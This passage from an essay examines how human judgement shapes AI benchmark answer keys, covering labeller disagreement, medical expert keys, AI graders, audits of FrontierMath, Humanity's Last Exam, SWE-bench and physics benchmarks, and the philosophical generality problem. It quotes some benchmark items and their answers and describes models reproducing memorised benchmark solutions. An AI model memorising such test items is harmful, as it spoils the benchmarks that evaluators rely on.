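The same happens when the labellers are experts. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, consider cases where three of five doctors give one answer and two give another. If the majority answer becomes the key, a sixth doctor from the same population should match it about 60% of the time. Her chance of scoring 80 or more on 100 such cases is roughly 1 in 60,000. A system that always predicted the majority would score 100 and appear far better than any doctor, though it would only be better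 at predicting the majority vote. Using an adjudicator doesn't remove the problem, because a different adjudicator might have decided otherwise, and Elangovan and colleagues would count the adjudicator's verdict as one more opinion.

Elangovan and colleagues checked their prediction on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists supplied the answer key, and three others took the test. The three were right 95% of the time where the first five were nearly unanimous, but only 63% of the time where they had split three to two. On the clearest cases, the radiologists' F1-score for spotting medical devices, such as tubes, was 0.98, more than 22 points above GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. On the most disputed cases, the radiologists' score fell to 0.72, while the models' scores stayed at about 0.76. A single average would obscure the models' weakness on clear cases, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting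 scores separately for clear and disputed cases.

Many researchers now treat disagreement among labellers as information instead of noise. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) notes that it can come from ambiguity or from different but plausible readings of the same text. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) gives the example of phrases that are acceptable in some groups and offensive in others, a difference that disappears when researchers merge everyone's labels. Munir and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing the mix of labellers changed 14% of the verdicts on whether comments were toxic.

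Some answer keys don't match majority opinion. Ying and colleagues asked 117 people about samples from nine benchmarks, covering subjects such as irony, social situations and moral permissibility. On average, people's answers matched the key 69.7% of the time. On a task about whether remarks were supportive, they matched it only 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The key for that task lists the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but participants gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 meant definitely supportive. If whether a remark is supportive depends on how people take it, this key fails by its own standard, and a system could lose marks for agreeing with most people.

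For such tasks, Ying and colleagues recommend comparing a system's answers with the whole spread of human answers. On the comment that divides people 60 to 40, the best answer would be a 60% probability of "offensive". This method would be a bad way to score factual questions. If 40% of doctors miss a fracture that a later scan clearly shows, a good system shouldn't be 40% sure that the bone is intact.

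Testers therefore need to know whether labellers are aiming at one truth or expressing different standards. Chew and colleagues write person *i*'s truth about item *j* as μ*ᵢⱼ* = μ*ⱼ* + δ*ᵢⱼ*, where μ*ⱼ* is the interpretation people share and δ*ᵢⱼ* is that person's stable departure from it. On a purely factual question every δ is zero, so any disagreement comes from hard items, careless or biased labellers, and momentary lapses of attention.

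To test whether the four labellers were aiming at one truth or had different standards, Chew and colleagues brought them back after two months to judge whether each label and its explanation made sense, without knowing who had written them. Approval should have depended mainly on the item if they were aiming at one truth, and more on who was judging whom if they had different standards. The estimated variance was 0.94 between items, 1.16 between judges and 0.23 between particular pairs of people. Chew and colleagues conclude that the labellers had different standards, but the results look more mixed than that, since items mattered almost as much as judges and far more than pairs, and there were only four people.

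### Expert answer keys in medicine

Some medical studies compare an AI system only with people. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) examined the evidence for 36 approved AI products that analyse images of the eye. Seven had no published evidence of their performance. The review found 131 studies of the others, of which 29 compared a product with human performance and used no additional reference standard.

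In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) studied a benchmark in which physicians judge whether an AI system's answers to health questions meet written criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Differences between strict and lenient physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing a few physicians would do little to reduce disagreement. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a question was ambiguous or lacked context, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer questions should therefore help, although ambiguity and missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

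A laboratory test doesn't always remove human judgement. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of pathologists reading breast biopsies, in which concordance was 75.3% overall and 48% for borderline abnormalities.

In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of experts can change an answer key. Five to seven specialists read each of 604 EEG recordings. When the researchers took the majority view of three specialists, the number of positive cases ranged from 4 to 18, depending on which three they chose. Against these keys, the AI system found a median of 71% of the positive cases, and specialists outside the panel found 50%. The AI also raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 93.9% compared with 98.4% for the specialists. Some of the researchers work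 for the company that makes the system.

At least 80% of the specialists agreed on 582 of the 604 recordings, but only 2 of those 582 were positive. The specialists agreed mainly about patients without the condition, and much less about the patients the system was supposed to find.

An AI system's own answers should at least not help determine the correct answers it is tested against. *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a commentary on a study of animal X-rays, objects that the study included the AI's own opinion in its consensus. Roxanne made the same mistake when she used her fuel gauge's own readings to check whether the gauge was accurate.

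### AI models as graders

Paying people to mark long answers is expensive, so developers often have another language model grade them. They usually validate the grader by comparing its labels with people's. For *AMA-Bench* (2026), at least two people labelled each of 300 answers as correct or incorrect, and a third adjudicated where necessary. The AI grader matched their labels 92.67% of the time, differing on 22 answers. Those differences would shift a system's score by about seven points if they were all in the same direction, and would not change it if they were evenly balanced.

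Two graders sometimes agree by chance, so raw agreement can be misleading. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead, κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ), where *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two graders agree on 90% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, their kappa is 0.8.

Testers commonly accept an AI grader if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the grader agreed with people 86.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) calls a grader human-like if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average of 0.801. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) and *ClinConsensus* (2026) also use agreement between experts as the point of comparison.

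This is a reasonable test when the standard depends on judgement. It is weaker on questions of fact, since a grader can agree with people by sharing their mistakes. It is also easier to pass when people disagree a lot. On HealthBench, agreement between the AI grader and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, and so did agreement between physicians. Matching such a low range is weak evidence that the grader is accurate.

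### Human perception in robustness tests

Robustness tests rely on human judgment, even though they check only whether a system's output stays the same when the input changes slightly, not whether it matches an answer key. For an input *x*, a tester may require that *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*′ within a distance ε of *x*, but someone has to choose ε. For photographs, testers often choose it so that people would not notice the change and would therefore give the same answer.

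That choice assumes that what people cannot see doesn't matter. Suppose a faint pattern in a scan, invisible to radiologists, turned out to be an early sign of disease. A system that changed its diagnosis when the pattern appeared would fail the robustness test, even though the new diagnosis was correct.

Text-based tests depend on similar judgements. When Gourabathina and colleagues changed patients' gender in medical descriptions, they needed to know that gender was irrelevant to the treatment in question, because it is relevant for some illnesses.

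Human perception can be a sensible limit. If staff are supposed to notice tampered images, the changes they cannot see are especially dangerous. In other cases, engineers can base the limit on the conditions of use, for example by adding as much noise as a hospital's scanner produces.

### Anthropocentric bias in testing language models

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) discusses when human standards are unfair to language models. Its definition of anthropocentric bias includes refusing to recognise real abilities that differ from human ones. The paper also distinguishes performance from competence. For example, a student who knows the material but fails an exam because of nerves is competent but performs badly.

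They call one form of the bias "auxiliary oversight", which means overlooking the possibility that a model failed for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it whether "every child has studied" is better English than "every child have studied", or by checking directly which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The direct method often gives better results, which suggests that answering questions about grammar is a separate difficulty. In another case, people appeared to beat models at complicated nested sentences, but the people had received training and feedback. Once a researcher gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better.

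A dispute about letter puzzles shows how hard such cases can be to judge. If ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ. Researchers found that models did well on these puzzles but worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version, which people saw as the same puzzle, was a different task for the model because it requires counting positions, which is easy for a person with the new alphabet in view but was hard for a model that could not run code.

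The other form of bias is "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. In Millière and Rathkopf's example, a model that had learned a general method of adding would be competent at addition even if people used another method.

Their argument matters more for claims about what models can do than for claims about reliability. A patient with a wrong diagnosis isn't helped if the model could have got it right under fairer conditions. She needs the model to be tested under the conditions in which the hospital uses it. The argument is also consistent with the warning Rathkopf gave with Heinrichs about strange errors, because a model may be competent in an unfamiliar way and still fail in ways that its users don't expect.

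### Whether a human origin makes a measure biased

Millière and Rathkopf accept that research on language models must presumably begin with comparisons to people. They object only to treating human ways of thinking as a requirement. A defender of benchmarks can similarly argue that the human origin of an answer key doesn't determine whether its answers are right. People invented the metre, but that doesn't make measurements of length biased in favour of people.

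*The Benchmark Trap* replies that benchmarks are unlike rulers because they measure abstract qualities for which no definite metric exists. This is a fair point about a benchmark for "reasoning" or "safety", but it applies much less to a test of whether a system can find broken bones. Where a standard does depend on people's judgement, there is an obvious reason to consult them, so doing so is not objectionably anthropocentric.

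An answer key can still be biased by its makers' mistakes or by the people they left out. *TRIAGE*, a review of how to evaluate medical AI, warns that a model may look accurate because it reproduces past bias in diagnosis. Suppose 100 women have a disease, but their doctors diagnosed only 70. Scored against the doctors' records, a model that finds all 100 appears to raise 30 false alarms, while a model that misses the same 30 women appears perfect.

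Checking the model against the same records could not reveal this bias. Testers would need better information, such as what later happened to the women. If they cannot get it, *TRIAGE* recommends that they report how they made the answer key and repeat the analysis with different assumptions about the labels. Alsherbini and colleagues did much the same when they varied the panel of specialists, so readers can see how far the results depend on which specialists were asked.

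## What re-checking benchmark answers has found

In 2026 several research groups re-checked well-known benchmarks, including some with questions written by experts and reviewed by other experts. They found many more errors than the benchmarks' makers had expected. When they corrected the errors, AI systems' scores mostly went up, because testers had been marking some right answers wrong.

### Errors that expert reviewers missed

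FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. The research organisation Epoch AI, which runs it, had mathematicians review every problem. It then arranged second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* assumes an error rate of 10% to be cautious, although the researchers knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems when they wrote it.

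These estimates were far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch promised a full human review and released a corrected version on 12 June. The change log in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, a total of 147, or 42% of the original 350. Epoch called the errors "small but critical" in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A single missing condition can change the answer to an otherwise sound problem, and a reviewer who doesn't solve the problem from scratch may well overlook the omission.

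Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 difficult questions from many fields. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, specialists found that 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted directly with peer-reviewed research. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work for Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, then checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*.

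Outside specialists judged each question and its answer, several AI models attempted it eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. The team's experts accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two separate teams of experts proposed corrections for questions that looked repairable, and the team's own experts chose between the corrections or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, for instance because experts disagreed or because the answer depended on unusual assumptions.

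Only 27% of the exam survived unchanged. Not all the faults in the rest were wrong answers; some were in the wording of a question or in the worked solution behind the answer. Changes in models' scores are a better guide to how much the faults mattered. Across eight models, average accuracy rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on the corrected exam, and by 30 to 40 points on items where the original question or answer was wrong.

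Hard benchmarks may contain a higher share of errors because of how their makers choose the questions. Suppose someone collects 1,000 questions, 20 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and keeps only those that a leading model appears to fail. If the model correctly answers 90% of the 980 sound questions, 98 of them remain. Nearly all of the 20 faulty ones remain too, since even a correct answer to them doesn't match the key. The finished benchmark has about 118 questions, and about 17% of them are faulty, compared with 2% of the original collection.

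### Software tests that reject correct programs

In many coding benchmarks, the answer key is a set of software tests. Each task in SWE-bench comes from a fault or missing feature that someone reported in an open-source Python project and a programmer later resolved. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix without seeing the tests. Some tests check that the problem is solved, and others check that nothing else has broken. The model succeeds only if its fix passes all of them.

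Some of the original tests were unfair, so in 2024 the AI company OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers for each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. By early 2026 the highest score on these was 80.9%, and progress had slowed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit of the 138 tasks that a model called o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

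One of the flawed tasks comes from pylint, a program for checking Python code. Pylint includes a tool called pyreverse, which draws a diagram of a program's parts. Python programmers can attach a "type hint" to a variable to show what kind of value it should hold, and a user complained that pyreverse ignored these hints. In the user's example, the variable `a` had the hint `str` (short for "string", meaning text), and the user wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

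The programmer who solved the problem wrote a new function named `get_annotation`. The tests begin by importing that function by name, but the task description never mentions it. Suppose a model writes a fix that reads type hints perfectly but calls its function `read_hint`, or adds no new function. The import fails with an error, so none of the tests in that file run. The model fails the task without anyone checking whether its diagram is right.

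Here, the answer key records one person's arbitrary choice as the only correct answer. OpenAI calls such tests narrow, and the engineers found them in 49 of the 138 tasks.

Another 26 tasks had wide tests, which check for things that weren't in the task description. One of these tasks involves a function in SymPy, a mathematics library, that solves equations such as *x*⁵ ≡ 289 (mod 17). Zero is a solution, because 17 divides 289 exactly, but the function missed it. The original programmer fixed this bug along with two others, and the tests cover all three. A model that fixes only the bug it was told about therefore fails. The remaining 7 tasks had miscellaneous problems.

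The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and a model with the record score of 80.9% failed 19.1%. These figures don't establish that bad tests caused nearly all the remaining failures, because a model can pass a flawed task and fail a sound one. The 59.4% also isn't an estimate for the whole benchmark, since OpenAI had picked out tasks that were hard for a model. The other 362 tasks may contain more flaws that nobody has looked for.

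### Contamination

GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, passed 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, from the website-building package Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning described such a parameter as "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", referring to versions of Django. It had learned about the parameter from its training data.

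Contamination occurs when a model's training data include a benchmark's questions or answers. It breaks the rule against using test cases to build a system, and it is hard to avoid in SWE-bench because the tasks and their solutions come from public code. OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three models from different companies for 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had access to the human solution, so in cases of strong contamination another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much of it.

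For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the task description. Given only the task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact change to Django's rule for valid usernames, including the line numbers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 repeated a programmer's comment word for word.

Contamination makes narrow tests especially misleading. A model that has memorized the pylint fix can pass easily, but any other model has little chance of choosing the name `get_annotation`, so the task tests memory more than programming. The 31 nearly impossible tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on the benchmark, while the top score had risen only 6 points over the previous six months. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer showed that models had become better at programming, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

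Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, found an odder possible case in a collection of competition mathematics. One problem asks for the smallest positive integer that appears in none of the problem statements at a contest held in November 2023. Nobody could work this out without the question papers, yet GPT-5 got it right. It may have seen the papers in training or guessed.

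Access to a benchmark's problems doesn't necessarily lead to contamination. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compared GPT-5.4 Pro's results on the material OpenAI had with its results on the material Epoch had withheld. On the easier tiers, where OpenAI has every problem but not every solution, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On the hardest tier, where Epoch had withheld some problems entirely, the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the withheld ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the hardest tier has only 48 problems, so a modest effect would have been hard to detect.

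### Broken tasks that models passed

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and more realistic. The leading pass rate on the new benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too, and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter picked out 286 suspect tasks. AI agents examined them under a researcher's supervision, and the researcher's final count was 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, working five to a task, counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

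The 80.3% pass rate is surprisingly high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task would reach only 70% on those alone. To score 80.3%, it must also have passed at least 75 broken tasks, or 10.3% of all tasks. That minimum is 7.7% using the agents' lower count of broken tasks and 14.4% using the engineers' higher count.

A broken task can also be too easy, because its tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. This was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, their figures imply that it also passed at least 5% of the benchmark, or about 37 tasks, with some other main fault. On those tasks, it may have guessed an unstated requirement, remembered the human solution, or written a good fix that happened to satisfy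 an overly strict test. A pass on a broken task can therefore be deserved, but it is weak evidence that the model can do the work.

### How far a wrong key can move a score

Let *s* be a system's score and *e* the share of questions for which the key is wrong. If the system gets credit for repeating the key's mistake on a share *u* of all questions, and is denied credit for a correct answer on a share *v*, its true accuracy is *s* − *u* + *v*. Since *u* + *v* can't exceed *e*, true accuracy lies between *s* − *e* and *s* + *e*.

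The table applies this to three cases. In the first two, every flaw the auditors found counts as a wrong answer in the key. This overstates the number of wrong answers, because some of the flaws were in the questions. The third case is invented.

| Case | Score | Share of key wrong | Possible true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record on SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% | 16.4% | 64.5% to 97.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro on the original FrontierMath, easier tiers | 50% | 42% | 8% to 92% |
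| A very accurate diagnostic tool | 98% | 2% | 96% to 100% |

The lower end of the range is often unlikely, because a system gets undeserved credit only when it gives the same wrong answer as the key. On a mathematics problem with a twelve-digit answer, that will hardly ever happen unless the system has seen the key or the same mistake is easy to make. True accuracy on such problems will usually lie between *s* and *s* + *e*, which helps to explain why the corrections raised scores. On yes-or-no questions, a system can easily match a wrong key, so true accuracy could fall anywhere in the range.

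Rankings often change little when these errors are fixed, because the same bad questions lower every model's score. The order of models on FrontierMath, for example, stayed much the same after the corrections. But Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a benchmark on which DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second place after researchers revised the questions.

A correct ranking would help a hospital choose between two diagnostic tools, but the hospital still wouldn't know how often the better one is wrong. The last row of the table matters most for that question. If the answer key is wrong for 2% of cases, a tool that scores 98% may be wrong in no cases or in as many as one in 25. Adding test cases would not reduce this uncertainty unless they came with a more accurate key.

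### Re-grading six physics benchmarks

A grader can also mark a right answer wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had professors and graduate researchers re-examine six physics benchmarks. For each apparent mistake, the physicists decided whether the fault lay with the model, with the grader, or with the question or its reference answer.

One problem has three identical balls touching each other on a smooth table, with a rope tied around them and a fourth ball resting on top. The task is to find the tension in the rope if each ball weighs *P*. The reference answer was √6*P*/18, and the model GPT-5.6-Sol answered *P*/(3√6). These are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the second expression by √6 gives the first. The benchmark's grading program compares how expressions are written, so it gave the model zero.

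The physicists examined 152 apparent mistakes on the three benchmarks that draw on published exercises and exams, and attributed only four to the model. This table shows GPT-5.6-Sol's scores on all six benchmarks before and after the corrections.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
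| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

Some of the rises are less convincing than others. GPT-5.6-Sol's original score on HLE-Physics amounts to about 95.5 correct answers out of 202. If the researchers had only dropped 86 questions that the model always failed, its score would have risen to 95.5/116, or 82%, with no new correct answers. Dropping faulty questions is reasonable, but on this benchmark the physicists audited only questions that the model had failed on every attempt, so any faulty question it passed stayed in and continued to help its score.

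The result for CMT-Benchmark, which covers the physics of solids and liquids, is much stronger. The researchers kept 49 of its 50 questions and used the same grader before and after, so neither removals nor a change of grader can explain the 26-point rise. However, they reworded or otherwise repaired 29 questions. Ansari and colleagues say the repairs only made necessary assumptions explicit, but this may also have made the questions easier.

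CritPt's makers keep its answers secret, so the physicists derived their own. Graded against these, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on 56 of the questions in their original wording. The official score of 32.3% covered all 70 questions, but even if the model had failed all of the other 14, it would have scored 66% overall against the physicists' answers. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences in the reference answers, the grading or the way the researchers ran the model.

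### Models that corrected their examiners

AI models have sometimes been right where the people who wrote the answer key were wrong. Ballon and colleagues describe a case that you can check with school arithmetic. The problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (*m*, *n*) for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists four pairs: (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). GPT-5 answered that the solutions are all the pairs for which *m*² + *n*² = 5(*mn* − 1).

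The key is incomplete because it omits the pair (9, 2). For this pair, *mn* − 1 is 17 and *m*² + *n*² is 85, which is 5 × 17, so (9, 2) is a solution. There are infinitely many solutions, because replacing *m* with 5*n* − *m* turns one solution of GPT-5's equation into another. This replacement takes (1, 2) to (9, 2). Swapping the two numbers gives (2, 9), and applying the replacement again gives (43, 9).

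Ballon and colleagues found this error while comparing two AI graders, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini. They took 100 of GPT-5's answers on which the graders disagreed and had two mathematicians decide which grader was right. In 11 cases the reference answer was wrong or incomplete, and in 3 the question was badly posed. Excluding those 14, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements, usually because it failed to recognize equal expressions. On the problem about pairs, however, Omni-Judge accepted GPT-5's correct answer, and GPT-5 mini rejected it because its instructions were to treat the reference answer as correct.

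The same researchers had already edited 647 of the collection's 4,428 problems and marked 247 as unsuitable for ordinary grading. Some of those 247 were missing their diagrams. In one case, GPT-5 responded that the missing figure was needed to find a perimeter, and Omni-Judge marked this sensible response wrong because the expected answer was 23.

Errors also turned up in the solutions to unpublished research problems. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The team at first thought that the best system, GPT-6 Astra, had made several mistakes, but when they went back to the specialists, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answers matched all the corrected solutions, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

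In January 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded a mistake in the wording of a public problem. Several models had found the right answer to the problem as written, 281718171540, but were marked wrong because the answer key gave the solution to the problem its author had meant to write.

These cases count against the idea that a correct answer is merely whatever the key's authors thought. If it were, GPT-5's answer would have been incorrect by definition, and there would have been no error in the key to find. The mathematicians had to divide 85 by 17 to find that (9, 2) was missing, because the key couldn't have shown them that. The physicists in *TheoPhysEval* are an even better example, since they gave up answers they had supplied themselves.

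A corrected answer key is still a human product, and someone may have to correct it again. But the objection that the auditors only replaced some people's opinions with other people's doesn't explain why the physicists changed their minds. They had no obvious reason to prefer a machine's answer to their own, except that they had found a mistake in their calculations.

The critic's reply is stronger where auditors had to judge what a question meant. For SWE-Bench Pro, auditors had to decide whether a programmer could reasonably infer an unstated requirement, and the agents and engineers often classified faults differently. Chandra and colleagues found two questions that did not specify which convention to use, and widened the answer key to accept the conventions the systems had used. Zhai and colleagues repaired questions only in subjects such as mathematics and chemistry, where reviewers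 could check the answers independently, and left more subjective questions in the uncertain group. None of the audits shows that there is a fact, independent of what people think, about whether a joke is offensive.

Re-checking gives the critics some support on a practical point. Specialists wrote and reviewed these questions, and testers used the results for months or years. During that time, a model's score measured how often it agreed with those specialists, including when they were wrong. The answer keys were supposed to record more than the specialists' opinions, but in hundreds of cases they didn't.

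### Finding suspect questions

Reviewing every question by hand is slow, so some researchers use statistics to choose which ones to check. In the Stanford project, Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong picked out questions that unusually many models got wrong. A language model then assessed these and passed the most likely faults to people. One benchmark gave the correct answer as "$5", and its grader had marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" as wrong. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the questions that the method flagged were flawed. This figure, the method's precision, covers only flagged questions, so the method may have missed many other flawed ones.

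*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a method that psychologists developed for human exams. Researchers estimate each model's ability, θ, and fit a curve to its results on each question. In the standard four-parameter version, the chance of a correct answer is

*c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *c* and *d* are the lowest and highest chances of success, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply success depends on ability. On a sound question *a* is positive, because stronger models do better. If stronger models do worse and worse, so that a negative *a* fits the results better, the key may be wrong. A trick question that fools strong models could produce the same pattern, so someone still has to read the question.

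The researchers traced some of the errors to older datasets, from which benchmark makers had copied both questions and mistakes. Two benchmarks may therefore contain the same answer because it came from a single source. The researchers also found a model whose answers matched 78% of the wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models. A model that repeats an answer key's mistakes that often was probably trained on that key or something close to it.

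### AI models as auditors

AI models helped with most of these audits. Epoch used them to find suspect problems, OpenAI used them to run and inspect code, and Zhai and colleagues used them to attempt questions and suggest repairs. This made it practical to check far more questions, but the models doing the checking may share weaknesses with the models being tested.

*From Small to Large* (2026) is the most heavily automated of the audits. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 questions from a medical benchmark that twelve models had taken. For each question, it worked out its own answer before judging the published one, and it could not see how the other models had answered. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published answers, examined all 136 questions Claude had flagged and agreed with Claude on 125. Removing those 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and barely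 changed their ranking.

The design guards against careless flags, but it can't rule out a mistake shared by the models and the reviewer. In 94 cases, none of the twelve models' answers matched the key, and at least eight models gave the same other answer. The flag stood in 59 of these, and in 45 the second reviewer chose the same answer as those models. The models may have been right and the key wrong, but models trained on similar text could also have learned the same outdated advice, in which case the reviewer was repeating their error.

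The audit also included 60 questions on which all twelve models agreed with the key. The published counts imply that at most six of the flags that stood were on these questions. The key may nearly always be right when every model agrees with it, or an AI auditor may miss errors it shares with the key.

Ordinary programs can have the same weakness. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) examines benchmarks that require a model to apply written rules. In some cases, the program that produced the reference answers and the replay meant to check them contained the same error, so the check could not reveal it.

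In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, the engineers judged each task before seeing the automated analysis. They called more tasks broken than the agents did, so the agents don't seem to have favored other models by overcounting broken tasks. The experts in *TheoPhysEval* rechecked their own work, although some of them had originally used AI tools to solve the problems.

The choice of what to check can bias an audit even if every verdict is right. Suppose a model scores 900 out of 1,000, and auditors check only its 100 failures. If they find 40 where the model was right and the key was wrong, they would raise its score to 94%. But if the key was also wrong in 20 of the 900 cases the model passed, its true accuracy is 92%. OpenAI's audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks and much of the physics audit covered only items on which a model had done badly. OpenAI and Alibaba also make models that compete on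 the benchmarks they audited, which is a good reason for someone else to check a random sample of the passes.

An auditor's independence matters less when other people can check its reasons. Ballon and colleagues used a council of AI models, including GPT-5, to help decide whether one of GPT-5's own answers was equivalent to the answer key. Two mathematicians worked with the council on a proof, which any other mathematician can check, so the result doesn't depend on the council being impartial. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a benchmark that goes further by having a computer check the proofs, with no answer key. The 125 medical questions are harder to settle because doctors would have to weigh the clinical evidence on each. The researchers have released the questions with both reviewers' reasons so that clinicians can do this.

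## Which cases the error rate is measured on

A system's error rate depends on which cases it is tested on, even when the answer key is perfect. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested programs that classify people's gender from photographs of faces. Accuracy was around 99% for lighter-skinned men but as low as 65.3% for darker-skinned women. A mixed set of faces would give a figure in between, and adding more lighter-skinned men would raise it without any change to the program.

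### The generality problem

Goldman's theory, which holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, faces the same difficulty. Each act of forming a belief happens only once, so only a type of process can have a success rate, and every act belongs to many types. The generality problem is the question of which type's success rate determines whether the belief is justified.

Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, give the example of Jones, who reads in the local newspaper that he has won the lottery and believes it. If the process that produced his belief is classed as reading the local newspaper, it is probably reliable, but if it is classed as reading anything at all, it may not be. If the type of process is so narrow that it covers only this one belief, it is perfectly reliable if he won and perfectly unreliable if he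 didn't.

The philosopher Richard Feldman warned in 1985 against types that are too narrow or too broad. When a type contains a single case, "reliable" just means "true". A very broad type, such as vision, groups good beliefs with bad ones, like those of someone who sees a maple tree in bright sunlight and someone who glimpses a shape in the fog. In 1998 Feldman and Earl Conee reviewed other philosophers' proposed solutions, rejected them all, and called the prospects "worse than bleak".

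A doctor who relies on a scan-reading program faces the same choice about which error rate to go by. If her patient is a woman over 80 who was scanned on an old machine, the program may have one error rate for all scans, another for scans from that machine, and another for that machine's scans of women over 80.

In 2004 James Beebe proposed, roughly, that philosophers should choose a type statistically, by dividing it for as long as some factor affects how often the beliefs are true. They would divide by lighting, for example, because it affects how often people see correctly, but not by the day of the week, which has no effect. Dutant and Olsson prove that this rule either gives no definite answer or counts a belief as reliably formed exactly when it is true.

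Jack Lyons shows how the collapse happens with an example. Suppose someone multiplies positive whole numbers by adding them, which gives the right answer only for 2 × 2. If both numbers can be anything up to 1,000, she is right in one case in a million. With numbers up to 10 she is right in one case in 100, and with numbers up to 2, in one case in four. Each narrowing changes her success rate, so Beebe's rule requires narrowing the cases until only 2 × 2 remains, where she is always right. Durán's verdict on NarxCare has the same weakness.

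### Buijsman's argument for a smaller range

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman leaves the type of process broad and asks which of its cases should count. He imagines a user who cannot see an image and believes an AI system's report that it contains a dog. She knows little about the system except that it did well in tests. Buijsman asks whether it is enough that the system is usually right, and over which images.

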